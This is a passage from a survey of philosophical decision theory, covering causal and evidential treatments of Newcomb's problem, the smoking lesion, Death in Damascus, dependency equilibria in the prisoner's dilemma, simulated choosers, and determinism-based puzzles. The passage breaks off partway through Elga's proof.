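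The same can happen with choices. In Schwarz's example, you are evenly divided between two hypotheses about the chances. On the first, your intervening to smoke and a later outcome, such as good health, each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent on both hypotheses. But if you condition on intervening to smoke, your credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and your credence in good health rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Jeffrey's formula would then recommend smoking for your health, even though you are certain that smoking doesn't affect it. Stern's formula leaves your credence in good health at 0.5 for both acts.

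Schwarz's example refutes Meek and Glymour's original claim, as it stands, that one formula could serve both sides. Stern later rescued the claim by requiring every hypothesis to assign the same chance to your intervening, so that intervening is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the chance of intervening in Schwarz's example were 0.5 on both hypotheses, your credence in good health would stay at 0.5. Stern suggests that part of what makes a choice genuine is that the chances don't favor any option before you settle the matter yourself. But upbringing and character do a lot to make some choices likelier than others. Stern doesn't insist on the condition, and says that if it is naive, that could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory. Somebody who accepts Spohn's principle doesn't need the condition, because she would never have assigned a chance of 0.9 to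 her own choice.

Schwarz thinks Stern's formula makes interventions unnecessary. By the time you choose, box 2 is either full or empty, so you can use two causal models, one in which the predictor certainly predicted one box and one in which she certainly predicted both. Within each model, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 even if you condition on the ordinary act. This is the theory of Lewis and Skyrms with causal models added.

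Schwarz is right if the models are detailed enough. In the smoking example, you need one model for people with the gene and one for people without it. If you use a single model in which the gene has a 30% chance, conditioning on the ordinary act gives 0.093 and 0.025 again, and you need the intervention to remove the correlation. So an agent has to either treat her choice as an intervention, which lets her keep her hypotheses simple, or specify everything in the past that her choice might be evidence about.

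### Sjölander's population of agents

While all these proposals score acts, Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses causal models to score the theories themselves. Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without defining "better", and that they rarely distinguish what an agent believes from what is true.

His models consist of *structural equations*, each of which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which covers everything else that affects it. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. For the smoking lesion, the equations are:

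- gene = f(error)
- theory = f(error)
- subjective model = f(theory, error)
- smoking = f(theory, subjective model, gene, error)
- cancer = f(gene, smoking, error)
- utility = f(smoking, cancer, error)

Each equation has its own function f. "Theory" is the decision theory the agent follows, and "subjective model" is what she believes about the population and herself. For anyone who follows the evidential or causal theory, the theory and the subjective model together determine the act. The gene can therefore influence smoking only if some people in the population follow neither theory.

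As Sjölander defines them, evidential agents estimate the average utility of the people who do each act, and choose the act with the highest average. Causal agents instead estimate what the average would be if an intervention made everybody do the act. He adds *personal decision theory*, on which an agent chooses the act that she believes would give her the highest utility herself.

His performance measure is E(U(d)), the average utility if an intervention made everybody follow theory d. He has in mind a policy-maker choosing which theory to promote through education or regulation. Greene's second experiment, which changed people's decision theories before the prediction, measured much the same thing.

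Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if two assumptions hold:

1. *Correct models.* Each agent's beliefs are correct about the quantities that her theory tells her to use.
2. *No direct effect.* The theory affects utility only through the act. If A is the act and D the theory, U(a, d) = U(a) for every a and d.

He also proves that, under the same assumptions, the causal theory does at least as well as the evidential one. The personal theory can beat both. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and that each person's better act is worth 1 and the worse act 0. Causal agents know these percentages, so they all smoke, and their average utility is 0.6. Personal agents each do what is best for them and average 1.

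The comparison is unfair because the first assumption requires personal agents to know more than causal agents. Each personal agent must know exactly what would happen to her if she smoked and if she didn't, while causal agents need to know only the averages. With the same knowledge, causal agents using Lewis's formula would also each choose the act that is best for her, since his dependency hypotheses concern the agent's own situation. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors have meant the personal theory when they wrote about the causal one. The theorem therefore shows more about the value of knowing your own case than about a new way of choosing.

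The second assumption can fail even without a predictor. Sjölander mentions that following causal decision theory might make people so introspective that they become unhappy. The more important failure occurs in Newcomb's problem. In his graph of it, one arrow runs from the agent's theory to the prediction, because the predictor may notice signs of the theory such as eye movements or brain activity, and another runs from the prediction to the money. The theory therefore affects utility other than through the act, so the theorem no longer applies.

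Both causal and personal agents take both boxes. Evidential agents take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor predicts both boxes if everyone follows the causal theory, minus the same probability if everyone follows the evidential theory. Sjölander finds that the causal theory does better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. Two predictors show the range:

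| What the predictor goes by | Predicts both for causal agents | Predicts both for evidential agents | Causal average | Evidential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | 50% | 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| The agent's theory | 99% | 1% | $11,000 | $990,000 |

You can't tell which row you are in from the predictor's past record. If age and education strongly influence which theory people follow, the first predictor might have an excellent record too. But if a policy-maker changed everybody's theory, she would keep making the same predictions, and they would no longer be accurate. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, with the gene in place of age and education and smoking in place of the theory.

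The evidential theory's success in the second row comes from recommending one box, not from its formula. Sjölander assumes that theories that make everyone take the same number of boxes are equally likely to lead to a prediction that people will take both, so any other theory that always recommends one box would do as well. A theory that told people to choose at random could do better if the predictor was slow to react to small chances of taking both boxes. Nozick's version of the problem rules this out, because the being leaves box 2 empty for anyone it expects to toss a coin.

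The second assumption generally fails when the predictor reads the agent's theory, because the payoff then depends on the theory as well as the act. Suppose the predictor reads theories perfectly. An agent who follows the causal theory and takes both boxes gets $1,000. If she had followed the evidential theory but something had forced her to take both boxes at the last moment, the million would have been there and she would have got $1,001,000. The assumption could hold only if the predictor reacted in the same way to every theory under comparison, for instance because they all recommended the same number of boxes, in which case reading the agent's theory would make no difference to the prediction.

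The weaker assumption that a theory affects utility only through the act it *recommends* still holds. The recommended act influences the prediction, but the act the agent performs doesn't, even though the two are normally the same. Personal decision theory isn't the best theory under this assumption. Its agents have correct beliefs about what they would get from each act, so in effect they can see into box 2, and they always take both boxes. A graph needs separate nodes for the decision and the act to represent the difference between the recommended act and the performed one. In Spohn's later argument for taking one box, the agent's own model includes both nodes.

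## 2003–2026: causal arguments for taking one box

Causal decision theorists usually include the act of taking a box in their causal diagrams but leave out the decision that leads to it. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that if they included the decision, they would take one box. Spohn had favored taking both boxes since 1976 and had accepted the defense that the predictor rewards irrationality, until it began to sound self-pitying to him. He had already treated Newcomb's problem this way in a paper on the prisoner's dilemma (Spohn 2003). The statistician Radford Neal also gives a causal argument for taking one box, but it applies only where the predictor simulates the person who is choosing. Neither argument requires a cause that comes after its effect.

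### Putting the decision in the graph

Spohn uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind that leads to an act, including beliefs, desires and the intention they produce. In a *reflexive decision model*, this state is a node with its own causes and effects. He thinks agents need such models because they can predict and explain their own acts just as they do other people's. For example, you can predict that you will brush your teeth tonight, partly because you expect to see no reason not to.

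The table gives four graphs of Newcomb's problem. Each also has an arrow to your winnings from the act and another from the prediction.

| Graph | Other arrows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | both boxes |
| Late decision | decision → act | both boxes |
| Hidden common cause | hidden factor → prediction; hidden factor → decision → act | both boxes |
| Decision as common cause | decision → prediction; decision → act | one box |

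In the ordinary graph, nothing connects the act with the prediction, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was. Adding a decision that you make in front of the boxes doesn't change this, because it comes too late to affect the prediction. But neither graph explains why the predictor is nearly always right. If two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they normally have a common cause, so Eells added a hidden factor that causes both the act and the prediction. He argued that a person who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so taking both boxes is still better.

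In Spohn's own graph, in the last row, the predictor detects your decision before she fills the boxes, so the decision causes both the prediction and the act, and the graph needs no hidden factor. If she detects it correctly 99% of the time, deciding on one box has an expected value of 990,000 and deciding on both has an expected value of 11,000. The evidential formula gives the same figures, but here they measure what the decision causes.

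Jeffrey's test of ratifiability used a similar predictor, who reads final decisions but can't foresee slips. For somebody who has decided on one box, taking one is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 991,000, so Jeffrey rejected taking one. Spohn in effect compares 990,000 with the 11,000 from deciding on both boxes and then taking them. The 991,000 is available only to somebody who decides on one box and then takes both, and nobody can decide to do that.

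### The arrow that remains

Spohn also wanted to show that a graph without a decision node can represent the same problem, so he worked out what happens to a graph when you delete a node. If you delete air pressure from the barometer's graph, the needle and the storm are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow from the needle to the storm. In a graph with variables left out, an arrow means either that one variable influences the other or that a missing variable causes both, so this arrow doesn't mean that the needle causes storms.

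To delete the decision from his graph of Newcomb's problem, he follows three steps:

1. Draw arrows from whatever caused the decision to whatever else the decision caused. (Here the graph shows no cause of the decision, so there is nothing to draw.)
2. Join the decision's two effects, the act and the prediction, with an arrow.
3. Cut any arrow into the act, because the agent sets it herself.

The barometer's arrow ran from the earlier event to the later one. If the arrow between the prediction and the act did the same, it would end at the act, so step 3 would cut it and nothing in the graph would reflect the common cause. But if the predictor read a record of your decision only after you had acted, the arrow would run from the act to the prediction, and step 3 would leave it in place. Spohn thinks this difference in timing can't matter, because the decision causes both the act and the prediction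 in either case. He therefore always draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, even if it points back in time, and calls it a "shadow arrow". The resulting graph looks like one of backward causation, and hardly anybody would take both boxes if the act caused the prediction.

Spohn applies his rule only when the missing common cause is the agent's own decision, and he assumes that she can't choose the act without making that decision. The shadow arrow depends on this assumption. A two-boxer may object that by the same reasoning you could cause a storm by pushing a barometer's needle down, but pushing the needle doesn't change the air pressure, which is the common cause in that case.

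Eells's argument is also an objection to this graph. Both philosophers assume that the agent knows her own decision, and once she is certain of it, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. In response, Spohn deletes that certainty along with the node. The agent's beliefs about her decision follow from the decision, so they can't help her make it. This preserves his earlier principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. She may have such probabilities in the larger, reflexive model, but she doesn't use them to decide.

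### The toxin and the three smokers

Spohn finds his argument more convincing in the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays you for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day. In his version, a brain scanner checks whether you have the intention. If you really decide only when the glass is in front of you, the graph has two unconnected parts:

- decision → drinking → illness
- scan → payment

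You should then decide not to drink. But if you decide by midnight, as you were asked to, your decision causes both the drinking and, through the scan, the payment. With the earlier utilities, deciding to drink is therefore worth 90 and deciding not to is worth 0. If you delete the decision from the graph, a shadow arrow runs from drinking to the scan. The next day you drink the toxin, because being decided, as Spohn understands it, includes refusing to reconsider.

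Kavka had argued that you can't intend to drink the toxin because you know you won't drink it. Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning. But most such plans still look good in the morning, whereas drinking the toxin looks pointless as soon as the scan is over. Spohn's answer works for people who can stick to their decision even then, but he gives no argument that everyone can.

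He supports the graphs with three stories about smoking:

| Story | Arrows | His advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking is harmful | smoking → cancer | don't smoke |
| A gene is harmful | gene → cancer; gene → desire → smoking | smoke |
| The desire is harmful | desire → cancer; desire → smoking | don't smoke |

The gene story has the same structure as Eells's graph. In the last story, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking, just as the decision causes the prediction in Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. But people don't usually lose a craving because they know it is dangerous. A smoker who already has the craving gains nothing by abstaining, so by ordinary causal reasoning she should smoke. The story supports taking one box only if she can control the desire as much as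 she can control a decision.

### Committed all along?

Nobody in Newcomb's problem asks you to decide early, and you may first hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that by being rational you were committed to taking one box all along, just as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if you had never considered the question. On this view, deliberating reveals the commitment to you, and the predictor noticed how consistently rational you were and put the million in the box.

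The comparison with belief has limits. You can answer the question about polar bears immediately from what you already know. You could answer Newcomb's problem as quickly only if you had a settled view of rational choice, and people who have studied the problem for decades disagree about it. A competent predictor who examined Spohn himself in 1990 would have expected him to take both boxes and left box 2 empty, although Spohn was presumably no less rational then.

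Neal (2026) objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that people can reconsider a view and reach a completely different one. Spohn agrees that this happens. He describes a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An observer may say she decided twice, but she couldn't have regarded her promise as a decision if she had expected to decide again later. Spohn therefore allows only one decision for each act in the agent's own model.

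This explains what it is to have decided, but it doesn't help someone in front of the boxes who is still undecided. Her deliberation comes after the prediction, so the graph with a late decision describes her, and she should take both boxes. If she settled the matter long ago, she has nothing left to decide, and the argument shows only that settling it that way was good. Drescher's predictor worked from a snapshot of the universe from before you were born, so not even an early decision of yours could have caused the prediction, and the graph with a hidden common cause is the right one.

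Spohn insists that his theory is still causal, since all the arrows in his reflexive graphs are ordinary causal arrows and he still advises people with the smoking gene to smoke. He adds that taking both boxes can't be what defines causal decision theory, because Eells took both as an evidential theorist. This defense is good. If an option's value depends on what choosing it would bring about, and choosing includes deciding, then the value of taking one box should include the money when the decision to take it causes the predictor to fill the box. Causal theorists already accept that you should bind yourself to one box before the prediction if you can. They can therefore accept what he says about each graph and disagree only about which graph describes a person who has just heard of the problem, which is mostly a question about psychology.

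The argument needs no new decision rule, because the problem contains only one decision. The 2012 article left open which rule is right for a series of decisions. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes one for agents whose beliefs or desires may change. Under this rule, agents also judge how favorable each change would be. His research project at the University of Konstanz treats the timing of a decision as a further choice, so an agent can ask whether to commit early or wait. This approach suits the toxin puzzle, where you have until midnight to form the intention, better than Newcomb's problem, where you may learn of the boxes only after the prediction has been made.

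### Cooperation as an equilibrium

The larger aim of the 2003 paper was to show that cooperation can be rational in a one-time prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, only mutual defection qualifies. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced *correlated equilibria*, in which a chance device picks a pair of acts, each player learns only her own, and neither can gain by doing something else. Even with correlated acts allowed, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A player told to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, because her beliefs about the other player are the same whether she cooperates or defects.

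In a *dependency equilibrium*, her beliefs vary with her act. The idea occurred to Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, 24 years before he wrote that article, but he put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. It starts with a single probability distribution over pairs of acts. For each player, every act a that has a positive probability must do at least as well as every alternative a′, when she judges each act by the beliefs that go with it:

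sum over b of P(b given a) · u(a and b) ≥ sum over b of P(b given a′) · u(a′ and b)

Here b ranges over the other player's acts. The following distribution passes the test:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| You defect | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If you cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If you defect, that probability is 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Both acts are therefore worth the same, and the other player's calculation is identical. Each player expects 1.5, compared with 1 from mutual defection. There is an equilibrium like this for every x between 0 and 1, in which each player cooperates with probability x. The other player's probability of cooperating is (1 + x)/2 if you cooperate and x/2 if you defect, and both acts are worth 1 + x.

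Mutual cooperation is the limit of this family, where x is 1. Defecting then has probability 0, so probabilities given that you defect are undefined. Spohn therefore approaches this limit through distributions that give every pair of acts a positive probability. For instance, both players might cooperate with probability 0.9898 and both defect with probability 0.01, with probability 0.0001 for each of the other two pairs. Cooperating is then worth almost 2 and defecting about 1.02. As the three small probabilities shrink towards zero, with the two that start at 0.0001 shrinking faster than the one that starts at 0.01, these values approach 2 and 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that this holds for every prisoner's dilemma with two players and two acts each, and that infinitely many dependency equilibria are better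 for both players than mutual defection.

But the definition is very permissive. Mutual defection also qualifies, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proves that any pair of acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium qualifies too, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends this result to games in which the players have private information. Some dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose two people want to meet and must separately choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If each believes that the other will be at whichever concert she doesn't attend, both of her acts are worth 0, so they are in equilibrium even though they never meet. Players can use the definition to check whether their acts fit their beliefs, but not to decide which beliefs to have.

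It also leaves open why one player's act should be evidence about the other's. Neither act can influence the other, and influence in both directions would be a causal loop. Spohn answers that a common cause may link the players' decisions. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, he therefore drops the assumption that their decisions are independent, but still assumes that their acts are causally independent. Players can break the link and defect, or maintain it and cooperate.

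This argument is weaker than his argument about Newcomb's problem, where your own decision causes the prediction. If a common cause produces both players' decisions, each player is in Eells's position, and knowing her own decision would remove the correlation. The causal case for cooperating would be stronger if each player's decision influenced the other's. Among Gauthier's translucent people, for example, a player's decision might show on her face, but prisoners in separate cells can't see each other. Evidential theorists don't need this influence, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses dependency equilibria to model their kind of reasoning.

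### Predicting from statistics

Neal thinks the players in a prisoner's dilemma should defect, and that people should take both boxes from most predictors. He complains that philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for 57 years without asking how the predictor makes its predictions.

One way to predict choices is to sort people into categories and look up what most people in each category did. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in food, churches, reading and ancestry. The predictor is right about 80% of the townspeople. She may use church membership, library records or bowling scores, but you don't know which, and nothing you know about yourself makes you more or less predictable than anyone else. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 800,000 and taking both is worth 201,000.

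Neal says you should take both boxes. Something must link your choice to the choices in the predictor's records, such as a book that you and your neighbors have all read. Whatever the link is, taking both is better by $1,000, just as smoking is better whether or not you have the gene. He thinks people find this harder to see in Newcomb's problem because there are countless possible links to imagine instead of a single gene.

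To make the causal reasoning easier to accept, he removes the personal prediction. In his *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box. If it is more than half, she puts the million in everybody's box 2. Otherwise, she leaves every box 2 empty. You learn only that the share is either 80% or 20%, and you consider these equally likely. If you think you are typical, taking one box raises your credence that the share is 80% from 0.5 to 0.8, so the evidential formula gives the same figures as in the town. Yet within any one population, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

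In the impersonal problem, one-boxers can't ask the two-boxers in their own population why they aren't rich. They could still compare populations, since everybody gets the million where most people take one box. The problem therefore makes taking both boxes more appealing, but one-boxers can still reject it.

Neal reports a more direct objection from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory. Ahmed argues that even if you would take both boxes once you knew what links you to the prediction, it doesn't follow that you should take both before you know. Your act is a sign of what is in the box only until you learn the link, so you face two different problems. Neal finds the consequences of this absurd, because an evidential theorist might pay to learn whether she has a harmful gene even though she would smoke either way. But this is unlikely to persuade an evidential theorist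 who already accepts paying to avoid information.

### The chooser who may be a simulation

A predictor can't reach 99.99% accuracy by sorting people into categories. Neal argues that a choice can depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict such choices, the predictor would have to scan your brain and run a detailed simulation of you thinking about the boxes.

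He assumes *functionalism*, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated person is conscious, and she too thinks she is standing in front of two boxes. While you deliberate, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. The real person's payoffs, in dollars, are:

| You are | The other one of you takes | You take one box | You take both boxes |
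|---|---|---|---|
| Real | one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Real | both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |
| Simulated | one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Simulated | both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If you are real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If you are simulated, taking one gains $1 million, because your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box. Neither act dominates the other. Neal gives each possibility credence 0.5, so the causal formula favors one box:

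U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Taking one box is also better under the evidential formula, by 999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, or 989,010 at 99%. This margin is nearly twice the causal one because your act is also evidence that the other one of you will do the same. The causal margin includes only what you bring about yourself, so it doesn't depend on whether the two of you make the same choice.

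The causal calculation favors one box whenever your credence that you are simulated is above 1 in 1,001, so you don't have to be confident of functionalism. If you are 99% sure that simulations have no experiences, and you divide the remaining 1% equally between being real and being simulated, taking one box is still better by 0.005 × 1,000,000 − 0.995 × 1,000 = 4,005. But if you were certain that simulations have no experiences, you would know that you were real. Neal thinks you should then treat the simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes.

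The calculation also assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one, although she will probably stop existing soon after she chooses. If she didn't care, only the possibility that you are real would matter to your choice, and the causal formula would favor taking both boxes. Neal replies that it would be bizarre not to care about someone whose thoughts are almost the same as yours. A person who cared only about herself at this moment would have no reason to care about her own future either. With these payoffs, the argument works if the simulated person values the real person's money at least about a thousandth as much as her own.

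The basic idea is older. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a short version in 2005, and Neal published one in 2006. Lewis suggested in 1979 that somebody could predict your choice by making a replica of you and watching what it did, but he didn't consider that you might be the replica.

Neal concedes that somebody who may be a simulation doesn't know whether the predictor has already filled the boxes, so she may not be facing Newcomb's problem as Nozick described it. If she isn't, he thinks near-perfect prediction is impossible in Nozick's version. If she is, taking one box comes out better under both formulas. Either way, the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is near-perfect is no longer a reason to prefer evidential to causal decision theory.

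That conclusion depends on his claim that only a simulation could be so accurate. If a predictor could foresee your choice just as well without creating anybody who deliberates, you would know that you were real, and by his own reasoning you should take both boxes. A good enough simulation may also be impossible, because quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a brain and nobody knows whether a rougher one would make the same choices. Neal suspects that it often would, but that some people's choices depend on details too fine to copy.

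An imperfect predictor might run three simulations of you and go by the majority. If the real person and the simulations all used a chance device, the real person would do best on average when each took one box with probability 0.99983. A single simulation choosing both boxes wouldn't change the prediction, and the real person would occasionally get the extra $1,000. This earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but Neal thinks it is enough to refute the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must always make the same choice.

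## 2007–2026: unstable choices, determinism and foreknowledge

Spohn and Neal kept the causal formula and argued about which causal graph describes the person facing Newcomb's problem. Other philosophers have objected to the formula itself. Someone who uses it assigns a credence to each dependency hypothesis, then compares her options without changing those credences. This seems to go wrong when her choice is strong evidence about the hypotheses, when some hypotheses can't be true together with some options, or when she gets news about the outcome before she chooses.

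### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

Death in Damascus, in which Death has already predicted where a traveler will go, has no ratifiable option, and it is just as awkward for the causal formula. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) works through a version in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and travel is free. Death follows an appointment book that he wrote weeks ago, which almost always names the right city. The traveler starts with credence 0.6 that it names Damascus, so going to Damascus is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6.

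You therefore set out for Aleppo. But as you become more confident that you will end up there, you should also become more confident that the book names Aleppo. Once you are 90% sure you will go to Aleppo, going there is worth 1 and going to Damascus is worth 9. If you turn back toward Damascus, the scores reverse again. Each city is worth about 10 times your credence that you will go to the other one, so the formula favors whichever city you think you are less likely to visit.

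In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow considers this a real problem, because permission to do something shouldn't disappear when you act on it. But he thinks the formula gives the two options the right values. Whichever city you go to, Death is there, and you would have lived if you had gone to the other.

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which one option looks clearly better. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Let a world without psychopaths be worth 10 to him, dying −100 and leaving the button alone 0. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, then

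U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Pressing the button wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, so the causal formula uses his present credence that he is one and gives pressing the higher value. But if deciding to press raises that credence to 0.95, pressing is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5. The evidential formula uses 0.95 from the start and gives not pressing the higher value. Egan thought that not pressing was obviously right.

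### Deliberating to equilibrium

Joyce and Arntzenius replied that Paul hasn't finished deliberating when he arrives at a score of 4.5. That score gives him reason to expect that he will press, which is evidence that he is a psychopath. He already has this evidence, so he should take it into account before he acts, and keep updating until his credences settle.

Skyrms's model of deliberation shows how they might settle. With causal scores, an agent's credence that she will take an option rises while that option scores above the average of her options, weighted by her credence in taking each. On the road to Aleppo, your credence that you will go there starts at 0.4. Aleppo then scores 6 and the other city 4, so the average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Because Aleppo scores above the average, your credence rises until it reaches 0.5, where both cities score 5.

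Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.95 if he were certain he would press and 0.05 if he were certain he would not. Pressing and not pressing have equal expected utility when that credence is 1/11, which happens when he thinks he has a 1 in 22 chance of pressing. Joyce holds that Paul may then do either. According to Fusco, Arntzenius thinks decision theory determines only which credences agents should end up with, not which acts they should choose.

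Neither answer gives Egan's verdict that Paul shouldn't press. If Paul reaches equilibrium and then presses, he will immediately have strong evidence that he has killed himself. Joyce can answer that Paul didn't have this evidence when he chose, but Paul knew he would have it if he pressed, which makes pressing look reckless. Ratifiability doesn't support Egan's verdict either, because if Paul were sure he wouldn't press, pressing would be worth 4.5.

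The traveler could do better with a coin whose fall Death can't foresee, since it would give her an even chance of surviving. But she may not have one. (Functional decision theory treats Death's prediction as depending on how she decides, so neither city is safer.)

### The seller who predicts her customers

In "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer argued that somebody could profit from this instability. A seller offers you two closed boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. After subtracting the price, your payoffs are:

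| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She can't have predicted that you would buy both boxes, so your credences in the first two columns add up to at most 1. At least one of them is 0.5 or lower, so you should think the corresponding box has at least a 0.5 probability of holding $3. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. But she predicts correctly three times out of four, so the box you actually buy holds $3 only a quarter of the time, and you lose an average of 25 cents to her.

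Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't prevent the loss. You might end up evenly divided between the boxes, but each would still seem worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so you would still buy one. If the seller can predict which one, she still makes money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then added an earlier offer. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller says that for 20 cents she won't offer you the boxes on Tuesday. You expect to buy one on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so you pay. You have lost 20 cents for certain, although you could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

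A causal theorist can reply that her mistake was buying the wrong box, since the other one usually held $3. She can add that when an evidential theorist buys nothing and the seller has predicted this, both boxes hold $3, so he could have made $2 by buying either one. Two-boxers use the same arguments in Newcomb's problem, but the arguments are less convincing here. A two-boxer who finds box 2 empty could not have got the million by choosing differently, but the seller's customer could have kept her money by walking away, and she knew in advance that buyers lose on average.

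### Bets on the past and the laws

Death and the seller can both make mistakes, but Arif Ahmed devised problems in which the link between the choice and the past can't fail. These problems rely on *determinism*, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time settle everything that happens at every other time.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes one of these problems for someone who is certain that determinism is true. You can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you will keep it down. The payoffs are:

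| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You have no influence over yesterday or over what the actual laws are. If c is your credence in P, the usual causal calculation gives

U(raise) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(keep down) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising your arm is better by $9 whatever c is. But you lose $1 if you raise it, because P is then false, and win $1 if you keep it down, because P is then true. Ahmed concludes that you should keep it down. Kment agrees, and compares raising it to betting that you aren't making that very bet.

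Ahmed's problem is harder for causal theorists than Newcomb's. In Newcomb's problem, a person who takes both boxes occasionally finds the million, so the causal formula compares only possible outcomes. In Ahmed's, nobody could ever win or lose the $10, yet the advantage of raising your arm comes entirely from those two outcomes.

In another of Ahmed's problems, you say whether a deterministic theory of physics is true, and you care only about saying something true. You are 90% sure the theory is true, so you should obviously say that it is. The causal formula can give the opposite answer, depending on what else would have been different if you had spoken differently. Lewis thought that in a deterministic world, the past would have been the same until shortly before you spoke, when a small violation of the actual laws, or *small miracle*, would have changed what you said.

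Suppose your credence in the theory is 0.9, and you think you are equally likely to affirm or deny it whether or not it is true. Affirming it would be saying something true only if the theory is true and you in fact affirm it, which has probability 0.45. If the theory is true and you deny it, you could have affirmed it only by a miracle that made it false. Denying it would be saying something true in two cases. The first, with probability 0.45, is that the theory is true and you in fact affirm it, because denying it would then have taken a miracle that made the theory false. The second, with probability 0.1, is that the theory is false anyway. Denying therefore scores 0.55 and affirming 0.45. In general, denying scores higher by 1 minus your credence in the theory, however likely you think you are to affirm it.

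One remedy is to hold the laws fixed instead and say that the past would have been slightly different. The philosopher Cian Dorr has defended this account of counterfactuals, which gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's problems. But Kment changes the first problem so that the difficulty returns. P is now the proposition that the laws, together with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday, guarantee that you will keep your arm down. Because P specifies that state, its truth depends only on the laws, which Dorr's account holds fixed. The formula again favors raising your arm by $9, and you again lose $1 if you do.

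### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that the difficulty isn't specific to any one account of counterfactuals. He considered all the theories he calls *suppositional*, which score an act by supposing that you do it and averaging the values of the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities on that supposition. They include Jeffrey's evidential theory and most causal theories.

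Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You may face either of two problems:

- **Betting on the laws.** You raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right.
- **Newcomb on the past.** You very much want H to be true, which is worth M to you, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T.

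Causal theorists would like to accept three claims. *Bet* is the claim that you should raise your hand in the first problem, because you think D is true. *Two-box* is the claim that you should keep your hand down in the second, because that gains you T whether or not H is true, and you can't influence what happened in 1900. *Suppositional* is the claim that some suppositional theory gets all such cases right.

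Elga's proof that these claims are inconsistent comes down to a chain of inequalities, in which "up" and "down" mean supposing that your hand is up or down:

P(H, down) ≤ P(not D, down) < P(D, up) ≤ P(H, up)

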